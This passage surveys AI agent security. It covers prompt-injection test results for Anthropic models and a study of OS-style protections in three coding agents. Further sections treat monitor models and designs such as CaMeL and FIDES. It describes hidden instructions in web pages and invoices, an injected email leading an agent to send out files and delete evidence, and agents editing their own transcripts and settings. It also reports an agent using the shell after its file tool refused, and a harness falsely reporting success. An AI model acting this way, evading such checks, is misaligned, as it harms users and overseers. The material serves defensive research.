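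The figures for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 don't show how much the newer model improved, because they come from different tests. Anthropic had retired the older test before it tested Opus 5, because its models were doing too well for the results to distinguish between them. On the same screen-control and coding tests, Opus 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, which failed in 7 of the 14 screen-control scenarios and 23 of the 40 coding scenarios.

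Anthropic's extra checks also help stop attacks. In the 129 browser scenarios described earlier, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 running in Cowork with auto mode on. Without the probes and the classifier, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios with extended reasoning on and in 15 with it off. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, also recorded no successes in 720 attempts against three Claude models in auto mode. Those attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7, so an attacker who could practise on the newer models might do better.

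Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise against the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But an attacker who hides instructions on a public web page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it, and doesn't need to choose a victim.

Comparable figures can't be worked out for most built-in assistants. In a mid-2026 comparison of four companies, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate of injection attacks rises over repeated attempts. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini.

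### Whether the established parts held

Anthropic concludes that in all its products "the standard primitives held while our own work around them exposed flaws". The standard primitives are hypervisors, system-call filters and container software that other people have attacked and repaired for years. Anthropic's main example of its own flawed work is the network filter that let the files out.

Anthropic's evidence supports a narrower claim. None of the failures it describes required breaking a hypervisor or a kernel. But the filter failed because it allowed an approved address, as it was designed to, and a well-tested commercial proxy with the same list would have let the same files through. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly" in that incident. The mistake was in the rule the filter applied, and even years of testing the software wouldn't have revealed it.

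The other two incidents provide little evidence about the strength of isolation, because in one the start-up code ran before the user had consented, and in the other Claude Code followed the user's prompt. The flaws in the start-up code support Anthropic's advice to review new components most closely. An assistant built into an operating system has many new components, such as the permission dialogs and the software that passes files in and out of a sandbox.

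The July report on Cowork came two months after Anthropic made its claim. It doesn't refute the claim outright, since sound components can still form a weak barrier when connected badly. But a user's files are just as exposed whether the fault is in a component or in how Anthropic connected the components.

Few other vendors have described their barriers in as much detail as Anthropic, so theirs are harder to judge. Willison (2026), in *How we contain Claude across products*, praised the detail of Anthropic's account and complained that vendors rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them. Anthropic has also published the code of the sandbox that Claude Code uses, so outsiders can check at least that part.

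## Tests on three coding agents: which operating-system protections carry over

In *Ring-0 by Default*, outside researchers Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked which protections from operating-system textbooks are present in the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. They found that most are weak or missing inside the agent, while the sandbox around it implements them better.

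The title refers to the privilege levels, or rings, of a processor. The kernel runs in ring 0 without restrictions, while ordinary programs run in ring 3 and need the kernel to grant them access. Li and colleagues mean that a coding agent has no privilege levels inside it. A request from the user and a sentence from a downloaded file both reach the same model, and either can lead to an action with the user's full authority. The agent itself is still an ordinary program in ring 3, so the kernel keeps it out of other users' files.

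### A checklist from textbooks

Li and colleagues used two standard textbooks to list 116 mechanisms in 19 groups, such as processes, files, networking and time. They looked for a counterpart to each mechanism in five agent products, using documentation, published code and research from 2022 to 2026. Studies of agent security usually start from known attacks, but a list from outside the field can include protections that nobody has thought to attack. This list, for instance, led the researchers to ask whether agents have a trusted clock.

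The paper compares an agent to an operating system because an agent shares the computer's resources among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps information between sessions. A web browser does all of this too, so the resemblance isn't unique to agents, but it doesn't have to be exact for the checklist to be useful.

| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
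| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 | Reading and writing files |
| Degraded | Present, but the protection holds only if the model cooperates or the agent doesn't take another route | 26 | Keeping file access inside the project folder |
| Missing | The researchers found no counterpart | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | The function exists but behaves differently | 14 | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its running programs |

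These add up to 116. Nine of those mechanisms also have a fifth label, "novel", which marks problems that operating systems don't have.

Four of the 11 mechanisms that carry over intact are protections, and the other seven are plain functions. The protections are separate memory for each process, virtual machines, sandboxes, and hooks, where the harness lets other code inspect a tool call before the call runs. All four work at the boundary between the agent and the host computer. Li and colleagues consider the degraded mechanisms the most dangerous, because the system still looks protected.

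Li and colleagues judged 84 of the 116 mechanisms from documentation and design. They tested 25 and relied on other people's published evidence for the remaining 7. The tests changed two verdicts, both from missing to degraded. They calculate that at least half of all the mechanisms would still be missing if their untested verdicts were wrong equally often. That holds only narrowly, and the tested mechanisms weren't a random sample. By our count, 13 of the tested mechanisms had originally been labelled missing. If 2 in 13 of the untested mechanisms labelled missing also changed, about 57 of the 116 would still be missing, which is just under half but doesn't change the overall picture.

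The map also describes coding agents rather than assistants built into an operating system. One of the protections it shows as missing is an identity separate from the user's, which Microsoft's agent workspace already provides.

### Rules in the prompt and checks outside it

Li and colleagues use Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to decide whether a protection is enforced. A rule written in the prompt, such as "stay in this folder", fails all three. It can be bypassed because the model may not follow it. It can be tampered with because hidden text in a document enters the same input and can contradict it. It can't be verified because nobody can tell from inspecting a neural network how it will respond to every input.

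Anthropic likewise tells users that instructions in a prompt or a project's notes don't change what Claude Code allows.

The researchers applied the criteria to eleven kinds of defence, including these:

| Defence | Impossible to bypass | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | Partly | No | No |
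| Hooks on tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Sandbox around the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The grades for hooks look too high. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a hook that compares each shell command with patterns of forbidden commands. The hook reads those patterns from permission files, so anyone who can edit the files can change the check, and its designers don't present it as a structurally enforced boundary. Lists of forbidden commands are also often incomplete. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that in a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, 69.0 to 98.6 percent were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

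The sandbox gets its third "yes", for verifiability, because Li and colleagues define the term more loosely than Anderson does. They call a defence verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, which is easy for a list of permitted folders. Anderson's definition also requires checking the mechanism that enforces the policy, and the Linux and Windows kernels are far too large for that.

### How the experiments worked

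Li and colleagues ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. Each run started in a fresh container with no route to the internet. They tested three permission modes separately: the default, a mode for editing files, and a bypass mode that turns off approval prompts and, in Codex CLI, the sandbox.

Each of these modes sets both what the agent can access and when it must ask permission, which a lecture at UT Austin treats as separate questions. Codex CLI has a setting for each. In bypass mode, the agent can access everything the user can and never has to ask. This is a reasonable test because many people use Claude Code with all prompts off.

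In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls. Such a run shows whether the harness blocks an action, whatever a model would have done. In others a real model made the decisions, usually five times for each combination of agent and task. Five runs can't establish that something always happens. If the agent does the same thing in all five, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is

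5 / (5 + 1.96²) ≈ 57%

so the researchers say only that they saw no exception.

They judged the results from the files and processes left in the container, because an agent's own output could be wrong. In one run, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had blocked.

All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, which makes the harnesses easier to compare but means that Claude Code and Gemini CLI weren't using their makers' models. Nobody was present to answer approval prompts, so an action that needed approval presumably didn't happen. Since people approve nearly all of Claude Code's prompts in ordinary use, a prompt that stopped an action in these tests might not have stopped it with a user present. The experiments show only where a boundary exists and didn't measure how often attacks succeed.

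### Checks in a single tool

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool writes outside the project folder, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Shell writes outside the project folder, bypass mode | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Built-in fetch tool checks the destination | Yes | No such tool | Yes |
| Shell can reach an internal host | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can change its own settings file | Bypass mode | Bypass mode | Bypass and edits modes |
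| Agent can rewrite its own transcript, bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No, because of an unrelated filter |
| Resumed session accepts a forged record | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 runs |
| Stopping a background task ends its process | No, but reports success | Yes | No stop tool |

Of the three agents' file tools, only Gemini CLI's still refused to write outside the project folder in bypass mode, even when the path led there through a link. But that check doesn't cover shell commands. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. No attacker was involved, and the model was doing a task the researchers had given it.

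A kernel restriction on the whole process also covers the shell. Codex CLI uses one in its default and edits modes, and it worked in the tests. The paper's statement that none of the path checks applies to shell commands is too broad, because its results support this only in bypass mode.

Claude Code's optional sandbox has the opposite gap, because it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's current documentation, blocking the sandbox from reading a folder doesn't block the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of approved domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Retrying a command outside the sandbox normally requires approval, but bypass mode removes that requirement by default. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or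 the company's sandbox software.

Experienced users can miss this gap. *SaltBench* (2026), a set of programming experiments, initially concluded that its sandbox kept the agent from reading the researchers' credentials, after testing only commands run inside the sandbox. The agent's file-reading tool ran outside it. A later check of 278 recorded episodes found that no agent had used the tool on a protected path. The University of Vermont now warns Claude Code users that a control on one of these routes doesn't automatically cover the other.

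Checks on shell commands can also fail by interpreting a command differently from the shell that runs it. *ParseGap* (2026) compared the two interpretations in eight production coding agents and traced the mismatches to 17 causes, 15 of them defects in enforcement. NCC Group, a security company, notes that some coding agents leave their sandbox off by default and that sandbox implementations vary between operating systems. Claude Code, for example, runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows.

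Network access followed the same pattern as file access. The built-in fetch tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked whether a request was going to an internal host, a machine reachable only from inside the network, but the shell did not. When given a task involving such a host, the real model reached it in five of five runs under Codex CLI and one of five under Gemini CLI, and never tried under Claude Code. The model was the same, so the difference probably came from each harness's instructions and tools. Codex CLI has no built-in fetch tool, which made the shell the obvious choice. Good tool design can evidently make risky behaviour less common, but only egress control on the whole process would prevent it.

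### What sub-agents inherit

An agent can give part of a task to a sub-agent, a second run of the model with its own input. Li and colleagues tested, in all three modes of each product, whether a sub-agent could write outside the project folder. In all 45 runs, it could do so exactly when its parent agent could.

Sub-agents never had more access than their parents, which is good news. Inheriting access is also normal in operating systems, where a new process ordinarily runs under the account of the program that started it. But an ordinary program can give up some of its privileges before it handles untrusted data. For example, a mail server can read incoming messages in a separate process that has almost no privileges. A sub-agent keeps its parent's access unless the harness restricts it first, so if it reads a stranger's web page, hidden instructions on the page can direct it to use any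 of that access.

Running processes under one account also exposes secrets. Programs often keep access keys in environment variables, settings that a process receives when it starts. Under all three harnesses, one process could read another's variables because both belonged to the same user. When the researchers asked the real model to read a secret stored this way, it printed the value in all five runs under Codex CLI and in four of five under Claude Code. Under Gemini CLI it masked the value every time, but the harness did not require this.

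A sub-agent's report can also mislead its parent agent. Each harness labels a report with its sender's name, and the researchers had the sub-agent put a forged label in its text. Claude Code rewrote the forged label, and Gemini CLI wrapped the whole report in a format that kept it separate. In Codex CLI, the forged label looked the same as the real one. The other two products show that this is easy to fix.

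### Models that monitor agents

Claude Code's auto mode and a reviewer in Codex CLI both use a model to approve or block actions. Li and colleagues tested what happens when that model gives no usable answer, for example because its reply is empty or the connection drops. They tried five such failures on each product. In all ten attempts, the product retried for one to three minutes and then blocked the action, which is the safe outcome, known as failing closed.

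The researchers also sent harmless actions to the monitors. Codex CLI's reviewer approved all 30. Claude Code's reviewer approved 14 of the 15 that reached it and classified the other, an action on a test file, as irreversible destruction. The agent then received a message that it could try another tool, which is awkward because that tool may lack the same checks.

The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could mislead a monitor. They point out that each monitor has to read the action it is judging, which the agent wrote. If an agent drafts a message that quotes an invoice, the monitor also reads any instructions hidden in the quotation. Codex CLI's reviewer is more exposed because it also reads tool results and the agent's justification, which Anthropic deliberately keeps from its own classifier. The Codex reviewer's verdicts are in a file that the agent can write to, so they aren't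 reliable evidence after an attack.

Monitoring also has a cost. Each monitored action used between 30,000 and 180,000 input tokens in Claude Code and about 6,000 in Codex CLI.

### Five problems that may or may not be new

Li and colleagues say that no operating-system defence transfers to five problems: logs that the agent writes itself, saved sessions that the harness trusts, the lack of a trusted clock, errors that arrive as text, and tokens that cost money. Later they make the weaker claim that each defence relies on a property agents lack, such as a log the agent can't write, and would work once someone restored that property. If so, most of the five problems could be solved with ordinary engineering that nobody has finished.

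An operating system's kernel can keep a log that the programs it monitors cannot change. A coding agent's main record is its transcript. Two of the three agents could rewrite theirs in bypass mode, so an investigator can't rely on the transcript after an attack.

Methods for protecting logs are much older than language models, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) calls the field comparatively mature. A common method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and each record *r* gets a hash *h* that also depends on the previous one:

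*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *r*ᵢ)

Changing an old record changes every hash after it. An attacker who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the latest one has to be stored somewhere the agent can't write. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies this kind of protection to agents and cites earlier work by Bellare and Yee on protecting the entries made before an attacker takes over a machine. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that, in its framework, each decision about an action adds exactly one entry and no step alters an earlier entry.

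Ordinary mistakes can still make a log unreliable. *Separation of Duties* reports tests in which a log silently lost 9.66 percent of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32 percent when eight did. Programmers have long used locks to prevent such losses.

Finding out which input caused an action is harder. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes recording the source and hash of each piece of text that enters the model's input, as well as what an agent passes to its sub-agents. This takes little storage, since a thousand records of 512 bytes each fill about half a megabyte. Such a log would show that the model had read a certain invoice before it sent a message, but not that it sent the message because of the invoice. An investigator can find the cause in an ordinary program by reading its code, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a language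 model, so this part of the problem is new.

**Saved sessions.** When a user resumes a session, the harness loads the old transcript into the model's input. The researchers added a forged record in the right format to the transcript, and all three agents accepted it as a message from the user. They don't consider this an exploit, because the attacker must already be able to write to the user's files. But a misled agent may have that access, so one injection could affect later sessions. Notes carry the same risk, because all three agents loaded notes from earlier sessions as instructions. Deleting a note left a copy of it in the transcript.

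The standard fix is to give each record an authentication code computed with a secret key, and to reject records whose code doesn't match. The agent must not have access to the key, so it can't be stored in an environment variable. A built-in assistant could keep it in the device's protected hardware. The codes wouldn't detect prompt injection, where hidden instructions enter the session through a genuine document, because the record of that document is authentic.

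**Time.** This is the least convincing of the five. Some rules depend on the date, such as a ban on changing a company's software before a certain day. An agent usually learns the date from text. Li and colleagues put a false date in a note, but it had no effect in 30 runs because the agent checked the computer's clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agent accepted it in all 15 runs. The harness could read the operating system's clock and apply the rule itself, without asking the model.

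An operating system reports a failure to a program as a number with a fixed meaning. A failed tool call instead returns text to the agent, and whoever controls that text can influence what the agent does next. The harness could use fixed codes for common failures, such as a missing file or a lost connection. But a coding agent has to read the compiler's explanation of what is wrong with the code, and that explanation may quote text from a stranger's file, so prompt injection through error messages would still be possible.

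**Tokens.** An attacker who keeps an agent busy can run up the user's bill. Li and colleagues found no token budget in the agents they studied, and they say no existing operating-system limit covers a resource that also costs money. That is true of the usual limits on memory and processor time, but people have long paid for metered resources. The agents already report how many tokens they use, so a harness could stop a task when it reaches a budget. As with any quota, it is difficult to choose a budget that doesn't cut off legitimate long tasks.

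### What a sandbox around the agent already covers

According to Li and colleagues, sandboxing an agent does not change their verdicts about what is inside it. This is because they credit sandboxes and virtual machines as separate mechanisms and otherwise count only what exists inside the agent. But users care whether a protection exists at all, and a container or virtual machine around the whole agent can provide many of the protections the agent lacks. It can cap memory and the number of processes, hide folders, and apply one network policy to every tool. Deleting the container also ends every process in it, including the background task that kept running after Claude Code reported that it had stopped.

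A surrounding sandbox also limits the damage if a malformed file takes over the software that reads it. The researchers saw Claude Code start a restricted helper process for every file it read, even plain text. They saw nothing similar in Gemini CLI, though their method missed one of fifteen short-lived helpers and might have missed others.

The sandbox helps less when a task stops halfway. Li and colleagues prioritize transactions, which ensure that either every step in a series takes effect or none does. Of the 65 missing mechanisms, 19 are in the three groups involved in transactions. A sandbox can help with files, because the user can restore a snapshot taken before the task, but this doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent. Operating systems and databases can't undo a sent message either. The researchers point to proposals for an extra check before any irreversible action, such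 as sending an email.

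## Designs that keep untrusted data from choosing actions

In the invoice example, a sandbox around the whole assistant can't distinguish the message that sends the accountant the total from the one that sends out the stolen letters, because neither message shows whether the user's request or a stranger's invoice led the model to send it. The harness has that information until it combines the request and the invoice into one model input. Some research designs therefore add a boundary inside the assistant, between the text it reads and the part that chooses its actions.

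### A separate model for each app

In 2024, Wu and colleagues built IsolateGPT, an early design of this kind. They borrowed the idea from browsers and phones, which isolate websites and apps from one another. Each app in IsolateGPT runs in its own process, with its own instance of the language model and its own memory. A trusted program called the hub receives the user's request, selects the apps needed to fulfill it and passes messages between them. The components that carry the messages contain no language model, so hidden instructions can't redirect them.

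An app that needs another app's help sends the hub a request in a fixed format, and the user has to approve it. If the exchange isn't part of the plan the hub already made from the user's words, the approval dialog displays a warning. In one test, a malicious email instructed the assistant to email out a sensitive file from the user's cloud drive. A version without isolation sent the file and then deleted the emails that would have revealed the theft. IsolateGPT stopped the attack because the mail app couldn't reach the cloud drive without the user's consent.

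The researchers ran 1,598 attacks against both versions. About 20 percent succeeded without isolation. With isolation, 7.6 percent reached a permission dialog, always with a warning, and the rest failed. The protection depends on how many people would click through the warning, which the test didn't measure.

IsolateGPT completed as many benchmark tasks correctly as the version without isolation, but it was slower. The slowdown was under 30 percent for about three-quarters of queries, but queries that needed several apps took about twice as long on average, 65 seconds instead of 30. A sample of queries cost 1.85 times as much. The researchers approved every permission request automatically, so these times don't include the time users would spend reading dialogs.

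Wu and colleagues excluded attacks that stay within a single app, which is a serious limit for the invoice example. One mail app holds both the invoices and the private letters and can also send messages, so the hidden text never has to cross a boundary between apps. The only protection left is a separate rule requiring the user to confirm irreversible actions such as sending mail.

### A program written before any invoice is read

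CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, separates planning from reading instead of separating apps. It builds on a pattern with two models that Willison proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and propose an extension. The steps are:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. At this point it hasn't read any email, web page or file.
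2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a value in a specified form, such as an email address, and the interpreter stores that value in a variable.
4. The interpreter records each value's sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may see it. A value calculated from other values inherits their restrictions.
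5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the call and the labels on its arguments and then allows or denies it. For example, one policy allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source.

Hidden text in a document can change the value of a variable, but it can't add a line to the program. In Apple's terms, separating the two models prevents action poisoning, while the labels and policies limit data poisoning. The labels also address the fault in Hardy's compiler, which couldn't specify whose authority it was using when it wrote to a file.

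### The invoices as a program

For the request "Total the invoices in my mail and send the sum to my accountant," the planning model might write this:

```python
invoices = search_mail("invoice")
amounts = ask_reader("List the amount due in each invoice", invoices, list[float])
total = sum(amounts)
accountant = find_contact("accountant")
send_mail(to=accountant.email, body=f"Invoice total: {total}")
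```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model, which has to return a list of numbers. If several suppliers sent invoices, the values would have these labels:

| Value | Source | Trusted | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search word and the fixed wording of the message | The user's request, through the program | Yes | Anyone |
| `invoices` | Outside senders | No | For each email, the user and its sender |
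| `amounts` | The quarantined model's reading of the invoices | No | Only the user |
| `total` | Calculated from `amounts` | No | Only the user |
| `accountant.email` | The user's address book | Yes, if only the user can change it | The user |

Suppose the policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. The hidden instruction to send private letters has no effect, because it reaches only the quarantined model, which has no mail tool and can return only numbers. The program allows only one message, which goes to the accountant and contains one number. The invoice task needed this narrow rule, and the planning model derives it from the user's sentence.

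The policy matters when the recipient's address also comes from outside. Suppose the user had instead asked to send the total to the address given in the accountant's latest email. The quarantined model would extract the address, and the interpreter would label it untrusted. The interpreter would refuse to run the final line whether the address was the accountant's or one planted by an attacker, because the label records only that an outsider could have supplied it. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an assistant takes a colleague's address from the messages in a chat channel.

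A false amount still gets through because the policy checks only the recipient. An invoice might list 4,800 dollars when the user owes 480, or hidden text might make the quarantined model return the wrong figure. In both cases, `total` has the same untrusted label as a correct total. A policy that also required a trusted total would always block this task, since all the invoices come from outside. Nikolaou and colleagues do require both the recipient and the amount to be trusted for payments. That is reasonable for a payment because the user can type in the amount, but here she wants the assistant to work it out.

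Each supplier may read only its own invoice, so only the user may read a total based on all of them. A strict confidentiality policy would therefore stop her from sending the total to her accountant.

### Labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that handles this case more flexibly. Its planning model works in the usual loop, requesting one tool call at a time instead of writing a whole program in advance, but FIDES controls which results the model can read.

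Every piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label listing its permitted readers. Data that combines several sources is untrusted if any of the sources is untrusted, and only people who may read all of the sources may read it. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D another, the permitted readers of a summary of both are

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

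When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model examine it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that keeping untrusted data out of the planning model's input, as CaMeL and FIDES do, allows more flexible control later. The planning model can also open the variable, but FIDES treats its subsequent decisions as untrusted, and policies can block it from sending mail or making payments.

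FIDES has two basic policies. One allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The other allows data to go only to its permitted readers. Enforcing both gives the strongest protection but would block the invoice total. Costa and colleagues point out that if a system enforces only the first, data can go to anyone else only on trusted instructions, so the system can assume the user intended it. A policy can also treat the parts of a call differently, for example by requiring a trusted recipient but accepting an untrusted message. This suits the invoice task, but it lets the false total through, as CaMeL does.

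FIDES can also handle some tasks in which the next step depends on what a document says. For example, a user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any of her three latest emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model answers only yes or no, and the planning model reads that answer. An attacker can influence that one bit but can't insert a sentence into what the planning model reads. With *n* possible answers, the limit is log₂ *n* bits, so a choice among eight categories gives an attacker at most three bits. Even one bit can do damage if a serious action depends on it.

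### What the tests found

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the workplace chat service Slack. Its attacks hide instructions in the data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and an ordinary agent in all four settings with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on the same tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with two newer models and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

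| Design | Settings | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | All four | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | All four | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | All four | 61% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | All four | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL with policies | All four | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| CaMeL without policies | Banking | 66 of 96 runs (69%) | 5 of 622 |
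| CaMeL with policies | Banking | 36 of 96 runs (38%) | 0 of 588 |
| Randori with policies | Banking | 103 of 144 runs (72%) | 2 of 1,296 |

The percentages for FIDES and the ordinary agent are averages over the four settings. The zeros for attacks on these two agents also depend on how the researchers counted. With policies on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues excluded after inspecting them. They excluded results such as calls that the policies had actually blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that changed only the wording of a text. These exclusions are fair in a test of whether the policies work, but a user may still care about altered text. The researchers also labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. A real assistant would have to decide what to distrust without such a list.

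In the banking tests, separating the two models provided most of the protection. Even without policies, fewer than 1 percent of attacks succeeded against CaMeL, presumably because most attacks rely on the planning model reading the hidden instructions. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, but the drop was large with both models tested.

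*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning. Banking is an especially hard setting for these designs, so the banking result is weaker evidence against this than it seems. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent. Better models do help with other tasks. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL failed 22 tasks because its program didn't do what the user wanted, and models that plan better would probably reduce that number.

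Randori's result looks the best, but Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. It also lets the planning model declare, before it reads any outside data, that the program may use a particular untrusted value as if it were trusted. For example, if a user asks the assistant to find a friend's payment details on his website and send him 50 dollars, the payment can't go through unless someone decides to trust the website. Removing these declarations reduced the number of completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. But each declaration also creates an opening for an attacker, who in the payment example could be anyone able to edit the friend's website.

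These designs also take more time. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt, because CaMeL generates longer programs. Each question to a quarantined model adds another model call in CaMeL and FIDES.

### Gaps in the tracking

Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL fails to label data that reveals a secret. Suppose a program changes a variable only if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret if the program changes it, but not if it doesn't. The unchanged value reveals that the balance isn't low, yet the program can send it out as public data.

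The other gap could affect which actions the assistant takes. If a program fails, CaMeL sends the error message to the planning model, which writes a new program. The message may depend on outside data, so a stranger's document could influence the planning model, yet CaMeL treats the new program as untainted. CaMeL censors the error messages to reduce this risk but offers no formal guarantee. Randori instead tests its program with simulated tools until it works, and only then uses the real ones.

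FIDES limits where data goes but deliberately doesn't track what secrets an observer could infer from the assistant's choice of actions. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the assistant had read something secret.

Garby and colleagues used a proof checker to verify the label tracking in the interpreter that runs Randori. Their design comes closest of those described here to meeting Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be completely verifiable. But the proof assumes that the initial labels are correct. If a mail tool labels every address in the address book as trusted, and the mail program adds senders to the address book automatically, the interpreter will enforce incorrect labels.

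### Who writes the policies, and which tasks fit

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right policy changes with every task. In its example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. But the agent has already read text from the page, and that text could influence any new policy it works out. Starting again with an empty context would be safe but lose useful information.

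CaMeL and FIDES avoid part of this problem by attaching policies to tools. A rule that the recipient must be trusted stays the same from one request to the next, while the program and the labels change. CaMeL needed 28 policies for tools with side effects in AgentDojo's four settings, and FIDES used three general ones. An operating-system maker could write such policies for common actions, much as Apple already attaches risk information to its schemas. Policies for less common actions would still take work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), for instance, left CaMeL out of one of its benchmark comparisons because CaMeL's benchmark-specific interpreter and policies didn't fit the common test setup.

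These designs are harder to apply to open-ended tasks. Costa and colleagues found that the right actions depend on the content of the data in about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. The designs therefore suit a mail and calendar assistant better than a coding agent, which has to read error messages to decide what to do next.

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to act on what it reads. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is summarising a GitLab issue, finds that it depends on another issue, and summarises both. FIDES can allow this by letting the planning model read the text and blocking only consequential actions afterwards. That works well for research and summaries, but not when the user wants the agent to carry out a stranger's instructions, such as the payment steps in a supplier's letter.

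### Questions and answers that reach the user

When a policy refuses a call, the assistant could ask the user to decide. In the test by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL blocked 26 of the 97 harmless tasks, so the assistant would have had to ask at least once in more than a quarter of them. Given how readily people approve prompts in Claude Code, many would probably approve these too.

Labels can at least make the questions more specific. A dialog could show the user that the recipient's address came from an email, not her address book, which is more useful than asking whether to send the message. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, could also let the assistant ask some questions earlier. It checks the whole program before any tool runs and sends any program that breaks a rule back to the planning model for repair. It can check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies this way. The others depend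 on facts that aren't available until the program runs, such as who currently has access to a shared file. If a repair fails, the assistant could ask the user at the start, while her request is still fresh in her mind.

A policy on tool calls doesn't check what the assistant tells the user. FIDES treats the final answer as harmless, although Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email could manipulate the quarantined model into producing an empty summary. A false summary could do more damage, for example by giving the wrong account number for a supplier, so that the user sends money to the wrong account herself. Allowing only trusted text in answers would prevent this, but the assistant could no longer summarise mail from outside. The assistant could instead show which document each statement came from, although the user would still have to judge whether to believe it.

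These designs also treat the user's own request as trusted. If she pastes in an attacker's instructions, as the Anthropic employee did, the planning model may write a program that steals her credentials. A policy that enforces the list of permitted readers could still block the theft, but only if it applies to actions she requested herself. That stricter policy also blocks the message to her accountant.

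### Use in operating systems

The published descriptions of Windows, Siri and Gemini discussed so far don't mention labels that follow a value from a document to an action, or a planning model that never reads outside text. That includes Windows, even though Microsoft designed FIDES. The companies may use methods they haven't described.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with meaningful functions. Apple's App Intents and Google's AppFunctions already provide such tools, but screen control does not.

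The operating system would also have to keep the labels when apps store data. In Apple's timer example, the clock app would have to save the origin of the timer's text along with the text itself. Aura, which labels values by origin, is still a prototype.

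## Isolating the parts around the model

The label-tracking designs assume that the software around the model works as intended. CaMeL's interpreter can't protect a user if loading her model file ran an attacker's program, or if another app has already copied her mail password. Most of this software is ordinary code that developers can isolate with established methods, but they often isolate only some of its parts.

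### Model files

A model file mainly holds weights, the numbers that training produced, but some formats can also carry instructions for the software that loads them. The riskiest is pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file is in effect a small program that rebuilds the saved object. It can call almost any Python function, including one that executes shell commands, so loading a pickle file from an untrusted source is as risky as running a program from that source.

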